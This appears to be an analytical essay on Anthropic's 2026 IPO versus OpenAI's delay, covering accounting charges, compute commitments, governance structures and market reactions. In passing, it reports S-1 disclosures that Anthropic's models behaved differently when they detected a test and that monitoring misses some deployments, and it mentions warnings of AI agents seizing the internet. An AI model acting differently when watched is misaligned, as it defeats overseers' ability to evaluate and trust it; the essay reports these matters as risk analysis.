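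A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $100 and lets the lender exchange the note for 10 shares, when shares are worth $10 each. A year later the shares are worth $40 each. The lender could now exchange the note for $400 of stock, so the note is worth about $400. A company that carries the note at its current value must raise the debt in its books from $100 to $400 and report the $300 difference as a loss, although it has paid out no money. If the shares then fell to $25, it would report a gain of $150.

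If the lender converts while the shares are at $40, the company issues 10 shares and the $400 debt disappears, so the company never has to pay the $300 in cash. Its other shareholders bear a cost, because the lender has paid $100 for stock worth $400 and they now own a smaller part of the company. The charge is therefore a fair measure of the early lenders' gain, but a poor guide to whether the company can pay its bills.

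Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and those notes are now converting into nonvoting preferred stock. Mowshowitz considers the notes behind the first-half charge already converted in practice. Once they formally convert, they cannot cause another loss of this kind.

The same effect distorts Anthropic's other results. Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026) reported in September that the company's draft prospectus showed a $42 billion loss for 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026, including a $94 billion charge. By subtraction, revaluation accounts for roughly $22 billion of the third quarter's $23.3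 billion net loss.

Anthropic's operations were close to break-even in all three quarters, losing about $1.7 billion in the first, making $974 million in the second and losing $567 million in the third. The company blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme and $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented on short-term contracts. It said such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity it buys for several years at a time. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

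Cash flow is a better test of whether a company is running out of money, and by that measure Anthropic looked even healthier. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in the first half, and Tully was surprised to find that it had spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets. That left about $3.45 billion.

Estimates of Anthropic's reserves vary, probably because they include different kinds of investments. Blake (2026), in *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*, gives $112.4 billion, Tully $122 billion and Mowshowitz $131 billion. By any of these estimates, Anthropic still had most of the $141 billion it had raised since its founding.

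### How $517 billion became $900.9 billion

Between September and November, published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments ranged from under $500 billion to $900 billion because the writers counted different contracts on different dates.

The Information's figure of $517 billion covered deals signed in the 11 months to August. Reuters then saw the draft prospectus and reported at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, in an article that KSL republished as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The figures are so close that they probably cover much the same contracts.

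The S-1 of 26 October gave the total for Anthropic's computing contracts only as "more than $" followed by an empty space (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*), so readers had to add up the contracts themselves. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion including leases of computing chips. Tully added up seven contracts and got $630 billion. Mowshowitz got roughly $800 billion. A week after the filing, Anthropic gave the total as $895.4 billion, and on 10 November it raised this to $900.9 billion.

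Leases account for part of the increase since August. Anthropic had begun to equip its own data centres, under a programme called Anthropic Direct, instead of renting everything from cloud companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company started signing these leases around 30 September and that they include $125.2 billion of rent over five years. New deals account for more of the increase. Anthropic signed a series of contracts with SpaceX between May and October, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, and its stated commitment to Google grew by almost $7 billion in the week between the S-1 and the first amendment.

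The final total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic estimated it would pay for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Those payments would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

Anthropic's payments are spread over many years. It must pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045, at an average of about $30 billion a year.

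Anthropic could also avoid some of the payments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the November total is subject to contractual conditions or termination rights. The remaining $682 billion or so, about 76%, has no such terms. This is close to Tully's estimate that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of the contracts he counted.

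Anthropic's commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are non-cancellable, so it owes them at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their computers. But it pays only as they deliver the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If a data centre opens a year late, Anthropic's payments for it start late as well. If the capacity arrives on time, Anthropic must pay for it even if it has too few customers to use it.

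### Whether Anthropic was short of cash

Anthropic could have paid its first year's compute bill of $70.7 billion from reserves. Four quarters of revenue like the third's, about $68 billion, would also have covered most of it. Anthropic submitted its draft S-1 four days after announcing that it had raised $65 billion, so a shortage of cash cannot have prompted the filing.

The strain comes after the first year, because Anthropic's compute bill averages about $117 billion a year from October 2027 if the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 includes the first year's payments. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level and compute were the only cost, Anthropic would fall about $3 billion short in the first year and $49 billion short in each year after that, so its $122 billion would run out early in 2030. Salaries and other costs would exhaust it sooner. If revenue instead doubled to $136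 billion a year, Anthropic could pay for the compute and have $19 billion a year left for everything else.

Whether Anthropic needed public money therefore depends on how fast one expects it to grow. At *The New York Times*' DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will produce. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expected to beat about nine times in ten. If it still planned this way in 2026, its managers thought revenue would usually be enough to pay for the capacity, and IPO money would serve mainly as insurance against a bad outcome.

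Anthropic had reason to want the insurance. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn notes that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had firmly committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. The company told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its own commitments.

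Anthropic could also have got that protection from its suppliers. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chipmaker Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, which also had an option to invest up to $5 billion more. Supplier money has drawbacks, because Google and Amazon compete with Anthropic and can learn about its plans from what it orders. But with these offers, Anthropic was not desperate for money from an IPO.

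The commitments may also be partly a result of the plan to list. Anthropic signed many of its largest contracts after it submitted the draft in June. Managers who expected to raise tens of billions of dollars that autumn could promise suppliers more than they could have if the company were staying private. If so, Anthropic needed the IPO money to meet commitments it had made because it expected an IPO.

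### Whether OpenAI could afford to wait

OpenAI's cash balance is not public, so outsiders can only estimate how long its money would last. The estimate here assumes that the whole $122 billion from March arrived at once, that OpenAI had no other cash, and that each dollar of operating loss used up a dollar of cash. On those assumptions, the losses of the second and third quarters would have used about $26 billion, leaving $96 billion. At the third-quarter rate of loss, that would last another seven quarters, until the middle of 2028.

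The estimate could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI's losses include shares it gives to staff, which use no cash, and it probably had some money before March. But investors may have paid in instalments, and OpenAI's spending on computing was set to rise steeply. Even with a wide margin of error, OpenAI could probably get through 2026 without listing, so Altman's remark that it felt no pressure is believable.

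OpenAI may still have needed public money. Zhang reports that its internal forecasts had it breaking even in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. On the estimate above, the March money would run out a year or more before then. In the first quarter, OpenAI had $2.2 billion of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, but spent $8.6 billion on research and development. It was also subsidising hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying, and it had cut the prices of its two newest models over the summer as business customers became more careful about spending.

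OpenAI had reportedly committed to pay $665 billion for compute by 2030, against $451.6 billion for Anthropic, and it had to meet those payments from a business that took in 42% less than Anthropic's in the second quarter. The two totals may not start on the same date, and OpenAI's revenue grew quickly after July. In July OpenAI raised its compute budget through 2030 to $750 billion, according to a headline linked from 每经网's *OpenAI二季度营收67亿美元，环比增长18%但亏损扩大* (2026). A budget can include spending not yet under contract, so this figure does not conflict with the $665 billion.

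Neither company had to sell shares in 2026, but OpenAI needed the money more. It had larger losses and heavier payments due before 2030, and it was further from making a profit. Large losses increase a company's need for investors but also make them less willing to pay a high price for its shares. OpenAI would have had to show investors much worse accounts than Anthropic, which could get good terms for money it did not urgently need.

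### Other reasons for Anthropic to sell shares

The best-supported motive is to get better terms on future contracts. A supplier that builds data centres for one customer wants to know that the customer will still be able to pay in 10 years. Large reserves and audited public accounts make that easier to believe, and may win the customer longer contracts or lower prices. For example, if Anthropic had paid 12% less for its $5.0 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter, its operating loss would have become a small profit.

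Anthropic Direct increases the company's need for capital. When a cloud company buys the chips, Anthropic pays rent as it uses them, but when Anthropic equips a data centre itself, it bears more of the cost upfront. Tully calls this a "highly capital-intensive approach" and infers from Anthropic's small spending on equipment until then that it is entirely new. Anthropic expects the programme to supply a growing share of its computing and to save money in the long run.

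Anthropic may also have wanted more capital than private investors would supply on good terms. Its IPO raised about $92 billion before costs, including the extra shares that the underwriters bought, based on the share count and price that Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed. OpenAI had secured only about $11 billion by 1 December in its private round that autumn. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of public markets, because OpenAI's accounts were weaker and Anthropic's own private round in May was far larger than OpenAI's. A listing also helps a company that expects to need money repeatedly, because it can usually sell more shares or bonds within weeks instead of negotiating a new private round each time.

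Tradable shares also help with hiring and acquisitions. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and after an IPO, staff no longer depend on the company to arrange or allow sales of their shares. A listed company can also buy other businesses with shares that have a public price. Anthropic probably welcomed these benefits, but OpenAI would have gained them too, so they cannot explain why only Anthropic listed.

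Existing holders sold 23.6 million shares in the IPO, about 2% of the total, and Anthropic sold the rest, so the IPO was not mainly a way for early investors and staff to cash out. Those who kept their shares did gain a public market where they could sell them later.

Anthropic's growth gave it a reason to list in 2026. Its revenue rose by 144% between the first and second quarters, then by 47% between the second and third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) noted both the slowdown and the return to an operating loss. Anthropic warned in the S-1 that it expected its growth rate "to decline over time". A company that expects this has good reason to sell shares while growth is still exceptional, because investors pay for the growth they expect to continue. Anthropic submitted its draft in the middle of its fastest-growing quarter of the year so far,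 but investors had the third-quarter figures, which showed the slowdown, for more than two weeks before it set the price.

The same reasoning could explain why OpenAI waited. Its growth had halved, from about 36% in the first quarter to 18% in the second, and a prospectus based on those six months would have shown an operating loss of $21.6 billion on revenue of $12.4 billion. Both companies may have been following the ordinary rule of selling shares when the accounts look good, although OpenAI's growth had already recovered by September.

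## Whether public shareholders make it harder to slow down

Altman's case for waiting depends on a listed company having less freedom than a private one to put safety before profit. Public shareholders can press a company by voting against its directors, suing the directors for neglecting shareholders' interests, holding the company to its disclosure duties, or selling their shares, which makes it harder for the company to pay staff and raise money. Anthropic and OpenAI both have charters that leave outside shareholders little or no say over who sits on the board, but a charter can't stop investors from selling.

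### What Delaware law asks of directors

Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors owe shareholders less than an ordinary company's directors do. In July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that ordinary directors must focus solely on making money for shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation "must balance stockholder pecuniary interests with the interests of other stakeholders". Gadinis (2026) cites the ruling to explain why Anthropic's board does not have to put profits first.

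Anthropic's directors have to weigh shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get. If the directors stopped training models for six months, they would have to consider the cost to shareholders, but they would not have to minimize it.

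Gadinis gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers believed the company was worth, so in Gadinis's view the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to turn down such an offer.

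Benefit status makes less difference for a pause than for a takeover. Even at an ordinary company, Delaware courts rarely second-guess an informed business decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. A board could defend a pause as a way to avoid a ruinous accident, and would probably win. Benefit status helps most when a pause is good for the world but has no plausible advantage for shareholders, even in the long run.

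Only shareholders, not customers or the public, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they must together own at least 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

A listing therefore makes these lawsuits much easier to start. At the IPO price, 2% of Anthropic is worth about $28 billion, but since 19 November an investor has needed to own only about 24,100 shares to sue. At OpenAI's March valuation, 2% is worth about $17 billion, and few investors could assemble that much stock. If OpenAI listed, thousands of funds and wealthy individuals would qualify.

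Such a lawsuit would be hard to win. Directors satisfy the duty if they are informed and disinterested and make a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Failing to balance properly is not automatically bad faith, so a charter can protect directors from paying damages for it. Shareholders would face the same obstacles whether they accused Anthropic of neglecting safety or profit. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

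So Altman is right that public shareholders could sue more easily over a costly safety decision, but they would have little chance of forcing directors to reverse it.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

The law lets Anthropic's directors put safety first, and the company's share structure determines who chooses those directors. Anthropic told investors that it has "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". It has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one.

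| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, but no more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds a single share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
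| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single share | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The Class F share gives the co-founders control without requiring them to own most of the company. Each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each co-founder's Class A shares are worth almost $20 billion at the IPO price, and they have pledged to give away 80% of that. These donations would not reduce their 50.1% of the vote, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. The Class F share disappears only after the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders in it for 90 days.

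The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the co-founders' votes decide the other three. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its S-1. The four trustees in office were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees elect their own successors. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) said they "hold no equity in Anthropic", so a fall in the share price does not directly lose them money.

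Outside shareholders have almost no power under this arrangement. In a passage that Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic warned that buyers of Class A shares would usually be unable to change the result of a shareholder vote. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes a similar warning that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers.

Investors had more formal power when Anthropic was private. Holders of voting preferred stock, the class that private investors usually buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post, loops (2026) describes that earlier board and suspects that an unpublished agreement gave investors further rights. After the IPO, the co-founders could decide the election of every director the trust did not choose. Going public therefore reduced investors' voting power over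 Anthropic's management, the opposite of what Altman's premise implies.

### A pause that outside shareholders oppose

Suppose Anthropic's directors stop training new models for six months because its researchers cannot control the latest one. The share price falls by 40%, and every outside shareholder wants training to resume.

Public shareholders cannot order the company to restart, because under Delaware law the board, not shareholders, manages a company. Their usual remedy is to replace the directors, but here they have no vote on the four directors the trust chooses. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the other three, enough to outvote all the public shareholders combined.

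Public shareholders could win a vote only if the co-founders deadlocked. The Class F share's votes would then follow the split of the Class A votes, so the Class A majority would prevail. But a deadlock would require at least one of the seven co-founders to abstain or leave, because if all seven vote yes or no, at least four must be on the same side. Even then, outside shareholders would gain control of only three seats.

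Several insiders could end the pause or prevent it:

- **The board.** Any four of the seven directors can vote to resume training.
- **The trust.** It cannot give orders to the company's engineers, but it can replace its four directors with people who want a shorter pause, or a longer one.
- **The chief executive.** Amodei may be able to decide on a pause or a release without asking the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring such decisions to go to the directors.
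- **The co-founders and staff.** Together they can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz. The co-founders have the Class F share, and employees have Class E shares, which carry votes on limited matters that presumably include this one.

The trust can lose its majority on the board if it is slow to fill a seat. In early October one of its four seats had been vacant since May, so its appointees had three votes out of six. Under the charter then in force, Amodei could break a tie, so he could have decided the matter if the trust's directors had wanted a pause and the other three had opposed it.

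Because staff can help overrule the trust, outside shareholders can influence Anthropic's governance through the share price, without needing votes of their own. Employees own ordinary shares as well as their Class E votes. After a 40% fall in the share price, many would have lost a large part of their savings, and the co-founders would each be about $8 billion poorer before their donations. If the trustees insisted on a longer pause, people with a strong financial reason to end it could overrule them. Staff might still support the pause, since many joined Anthropic because of its position on safety.

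It is unclear whether investors can also remove the trust. In June, Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, said that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could dissolve it and dismiss the directors it had appointed. He called this a "kill switch" and thought it would make trustees back down before they did anything investors really hated (Gioino, 2026, *Harvard Law*). Loops found no such power in the October charter and assumed that it was in the unpublished trust agreement. Both accounts predate the S-1. Mowshowitz, who read the S-1, names founders and employees as the people who can overrule the trust, so investors may have lost that power at the IPO.

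Under these rules, outside shareholders cannot end a pause that the co-founders and trustees support. But the rules do much less to make Anthropic pause when its managers want to continue. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to stop a release would survive a missed revenue target. That is a better test than whether it would survive a shareholder revolt, because the people with that authority would also have missed the target.

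### What a listing would change at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation has broader formal powers than Anthropic's trust. It can appoint and remove every director of the for-profit business. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

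The terms of the 2025 conversion also addressed the conflict Altman described. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, whereas Anthropic's directors must always give those interests some weight. OpenAI's board therefore has an unusually strong legal basis for a costly pause, and would keep it after a listing unless the attorneys general agreed to change the terms.

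The Foundation shares most of its directors with the company it oversees, which weakens its oversight. The partial exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the Foundation in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Day to day, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group has advised him.

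The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. Its 26% stake was worth about $220 billion at the March valuation, so a pause that cut OpenAI's value by a fifth would cost the Foundation about $44 billion it could otherwise spend on charity. Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law specialist, thinks the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees have less formal power, but they don't have a stake of this kind.

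In the September interview, Altman defended the "incredibly complicated structure" that lets OpenAI act against its shareholders' interests. According to Ma, he said "this moment that we're in now is kind of why" the company had put up with it. This is a good reason to keep the structure but a weak reason to avoid a listing. If the structure's protections work, they should also work at a listed company, where the Foundation would still choose the directors and the safety committee could still stop a release.

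Altman could reply that the protections might be weakened during preparations for an IPO, before public investors owned any shares. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general to ask for looser terms, should its structure make it hard to list "at a reasonable valuation". OpenAI could keep the existing terms and accept a lower valuation, but in June Altman had reportedly refused to list below $1 trillion.

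### Pressure on private companies

The best-known test of OpenAI's governance came in November 2023, when it was a private company. Its non-profit board, which then had full formal control, dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and other investors pressed for his return. Four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

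An independent review later blamed the dispute on a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, so it was not straightforwardly about safety. Still, it is strong evidence against the idea that private ownership protects directors who make unpopular decisions. Although OpenAI was not listed, its employees knew they might lose money because of the board's decision. They had been about to sell some of their stakes in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

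Private investors can also negotiate rights that ordinary public shareholders often lack, such as board seats, vetoes over certain decisions and access to internal accounts. A company that needs another funding round has to keep these investors content. OpenAI spent the autumn of 2026 asking such investors for up to $30 billion, and a long pause in development during those talks could have ended them.

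Suppliers and lenders want to be paid whether or not a company is listed. Anthropic and OpenAI both need revenue from new models to meet compute commitments they took on while private. That need is probably a greater obstacle to a long pause than any shareholder vote.

Public investors do not always want a company to go faster. The research firm Forrester expected the IPO to make Anthropic choose between its research plans and its financial results. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that the company would make its coding tool cheaper to run before making it more capable. Investors who demand profits sooner may leave a company with less to spend on training larger models, though cutting costs is not the same as making models safer.

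### What voting control does not protect

The effect of the share price best supports Altman's view. A low price makes hiring and fundraising more expensive, however the votes are divided. In October, Kahn (2026) expected the IPO to put growing pressure on Anthropic's governance, even though outside shareholders would have so little formal power (*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

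A low share price hurts a company more the sooner it needs to sell more shares. Anthropic had large enough reserves to ignore a bad year in the market, provided its staff stayed. OpenAI was making heavy losses and expected to need new money repeatedly, so it would have found a falling price much harder to ignore if it were listed. Altman's premise therefore fits his own company better than Anthropic, although private investors would also have paid OpenAI less after a long pause.

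Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), published the day after Anthropic's June announcement, suggested that some investors could discount the stock because the company's benefit status requires it to balance profit against other interests. Unequal voting rights seem less of a problem for investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies with two classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. This does not show that founder control improves results, because successful founders can demand more votes, but it does show that investors have often done well despite having little say.

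Voting control does not protect a company from lawsuits over disclosure. Even if a founder uses 50.1% of the votes to keep a pause in place, investors can still sue, claiming that the company hid the problem that led to the pause.

The disclosure rules behind such lawsuits also produce information that outsiders can use. Anthropic's S-1 contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, in which the company admits that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes more of its code. Gadinis considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's approach, because people inside a failing company usually know about the trouble long before outsiders do. A listing gives those insiders a legal reason to report some of what they know.

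OpenAI has no equivalent document. Aprill complains that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires so little disclosure. Private ownership gives OpenAI more room to pause or carry on without the public knowing. If its safety committee overruled Altman, or decided not to, the public might never find out.

### Critics and defenders of founder control

Fried objects to both designs because they let people override investors without bearing the cost. In a paper with Idan Reiter, he compares them with the governance of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever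 lost more than $20 billion of market value within months. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, so the directors' refusal led to the outcome they had tried to prevent.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and he kept his. He considers Anthropic the better model, largely because of the investors' kill switch he described in June. If investors no longer have it, the trustees are freer to defend the mission, but by his reasoning they are also more likely to provoke a fight they cannot win. His warning rests on only three companies, and the comparison with Ben & Jerry's is imperfect because Unilever could bypass the directors as the owner of the business, while no outside shareholder owns Anthropic in that way.

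Other critics worry more about the founders' power than the trustees'. Mowshowitz concludes that the co-founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they want, and that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' careers support the second point. Frazier called choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and noted that the founders had helped select the first trustees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic can also put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that nominates directors, because Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company.

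Supporters see a benefit in separating ownership from control. *Neela Hummel on Anthropic* (How Is Incorruptible Going?, 2026) quotes Hummel, a financial planner, praising the company for separating "two roles we usually conflate: economics and stewardship". Shareholders receive the profits, and people with a duty to the mission choose most of the board. Anthropic told investors that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which may be true of the present seven. Once enough of them have left and the Class F share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders will still be unable to replace the board quickly. The trust will continue to choose the majority.

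Hummel's argument works best if the stewards are more cautious than the shareholders, but the shareholders could be the more cautious group. A pension fund that invests for people who will retire in 2060 has good reason to fear a catastrophe, and might want Anthropic to slow down when its founders are determined to stay ahead of OpenAI. The fund would have as little power to start a pause as other shareholders would have to end one.

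## How investors and the press read the contrast in September

Altman's remarks and Amodei's essay both appeared on a Saturday, so investors could not respond until Monday 14 September. They then mostly sold shares in companies that make AI chips or chipmaking equipment. The broad US indexes fell only slightly.

### What fell on 14 September

The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, closed 0.48% lower, undoing about half of Friday's gain. *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (Xinhua, 2026) attributed the fall to the AI executives' unexpected calls for a slowdown. Individual shares moved much further, as closing prices in *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026) and *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (APA, 2026) show. Most of the Asian prices below come from *Asian shares mixed, SoftBank shares plunge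 after calls to slow AI industry* (ABC News, 2026), published shortly before the Tokyo close. The prices for the big data-centre builders are from that morning in New York, as reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026).

| Group | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| US indexes | Dow Jones −0.29%; S&P 500 −0.48%; Nasdaq Composite −0.56% |
| Asian indexes | South Korea's Kospi −2.5%; Japan's Nikkei −0.8%; Hong Kong's Hang Seng +0.3% |
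| US-listed chip companies | Nvidia −3.3%; AMD −4%; Micron and Sandisk about −5%; Arm, Marvell and Applied Materials −7.1% to −9.7% |
| Chip companies elsewhere | ASML −6%; Kioxia −6%; SK Hynix −5.3%; Samsung −2.8%; TSMC −1.2% |
| SoftBank | Down by as much as 13% |
| Data-centre builders | Alphabet almost +2%; Microsoft +1.6%; Meta +1.4%; Amazon −1.6% |
| Cybersecurity companies | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta +12% to +14% |

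The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, was down almost 6% on Monday morning. It was still up nearly 60% for 2026, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026).

### Slowdown calls, oil or interest rates

Investors had other reasons to sell that Monday. Saudi Arabia had shut a major oil pipeline after an attack, and Brent crude passed $108 a barrel during the day, up from about $72 before the Iran war began in February. The yield on 10-year US government bonds touched 5%. Traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday. Higher rates reduce what future profits are worth today, which tends to hurt fast-growing technology companies most.

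Oil and interest rates could explain why the indexes fell, but they don't explain well which shares fell. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are also priced on future profits, and they rose. Higher oil prices also wouldn't add 12% or more to a cybersecurity company's value in one day. Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might seize the internet could easily have that effect, because frightened companies buy more protection.

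The day's trading supports the same reading. APA reported that oil gave up part of its gains after President Trump said that Russia and Ukraine wanted to stop attacking each other's energy plants, and that the US indexes recovered some of their losses. Chip companies' shares still closed sharply down. On Tuesday the S&P 500 fell another 0.52%, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) linked to expectations of a rate rise. The market as a whole had fallen no more than that on Monday, after a weekend of warnings about human extinction.

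The effect of the slowdown calls is harder to separate from that of OpenAI's delay, because no market opened between the two announcements. But the delay gave investors little reason to sell chipmakers' shares, since it could reduce demand for chips only if OpenAI raised less money and so bought less computing capacity. A slowdown in AI development would reduce demand directly.

Gil Luria, the D.A. Davidson analyst, told Roytburg that the data-centre builders might even gain. If AI kept improving quickly, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google would keep building to meet demand. If progress slowed, they could stop building and "just digest what they have". He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged because it kept using the ones it had.

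BofA Global Research, quoted by Reuters, expected Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle to invest about $795 billion in 2026 and $1.08 trillion in 2027. If they held spending at the 2026 level, their suppliers would receive about $285 billion less than expected in 2027. Chipmakers could therefore lose a great deal of expected revenue even if nobody cancelled an existing project.

### SoftBank in June and in September

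SoftBank had more to lose from OpenAI's delay than any chipmaker, because it expected to have invested about $65 billion in OpenAI by October. Its shares had fallen by as much as 13% on 26 June, when newspapers reported that the listing might slip to 2027. IANS's *SoftBank stock plunges 13 pc on reports of possible OpenAI IPO delay* (2026) reports that hopes of an early listing had lifted SoftBank's market value above Toyota's. A listing would also have given one of SoftBank's largest investments a public price, and might have narrowed the gap between SoftBank's market value and the higher value of its holdings.

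News that investors already expect should move a price less than a surprise does. Suppose SoftBank's shares are worth 100 if OpenAI lists in 2026 and 90 if it waits until 2027. Investors who see an 80% chance of a 2026 listing will pay 98. If newspaper reports lead them to lower that chance to 30%, the price falls about 5%, to 93. When Altman later rules out a 2026 listing, the price falls about another 3%, to 90. By September, OpenAI's finance chief had also told staff to expect a listing in 2027, if not sooner, so Altman's confirmation should have mattered less than the June reports.

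Yet SoftBank fell just as far in September as in June. Part of the June fall had nothing to do with OpenAI, because the Kospi lost nearly 6% that day in a downturn among Asian technology stocks, according to Morningstar. On 14 September the Kospi was down only 2.5%. SoftBank therefore did worse than the Kospi by roughly seven percentage points in June and by around nine or ten in September. The comparison is crude because the Kospi is a Korean index and SoftBank is a Japanese company, but it makes the September fall harder to explain. If investors already knew about the listing date, they must have been reacting mostly to something else.

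The most likely cause of the fall is the prospect of a slowdown in AI development. Dan Baker, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told the Associated Press that the fall probably reflected the possibility that regulators would slow development, and perhaps also the risk that further losses of control would do so. He did not mention the IPO. SoftBank's shares are an imperfect guide to investors' view of OpenAI because SoftBank also owns most of the chip designer Arm, which was among the worst performers in New York later that day.

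SoftBank's debts made any bad news about OpenAI worse for SoftBank. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, published on the day SoftBank's shares fell, that the company had secured another loan to pay for its OpenAI investment. The loan brought the total it had raised from loans and bonds that year to about $37 billion, and it was meeting investors about selling up to $20 billion of high-risk bonds. SoftBank must pay interest on this debt while it holds OpenAI shares it cannot easily sell, so a later listing means more interest, and slower growth at OpenAI might mean a smaller gain.

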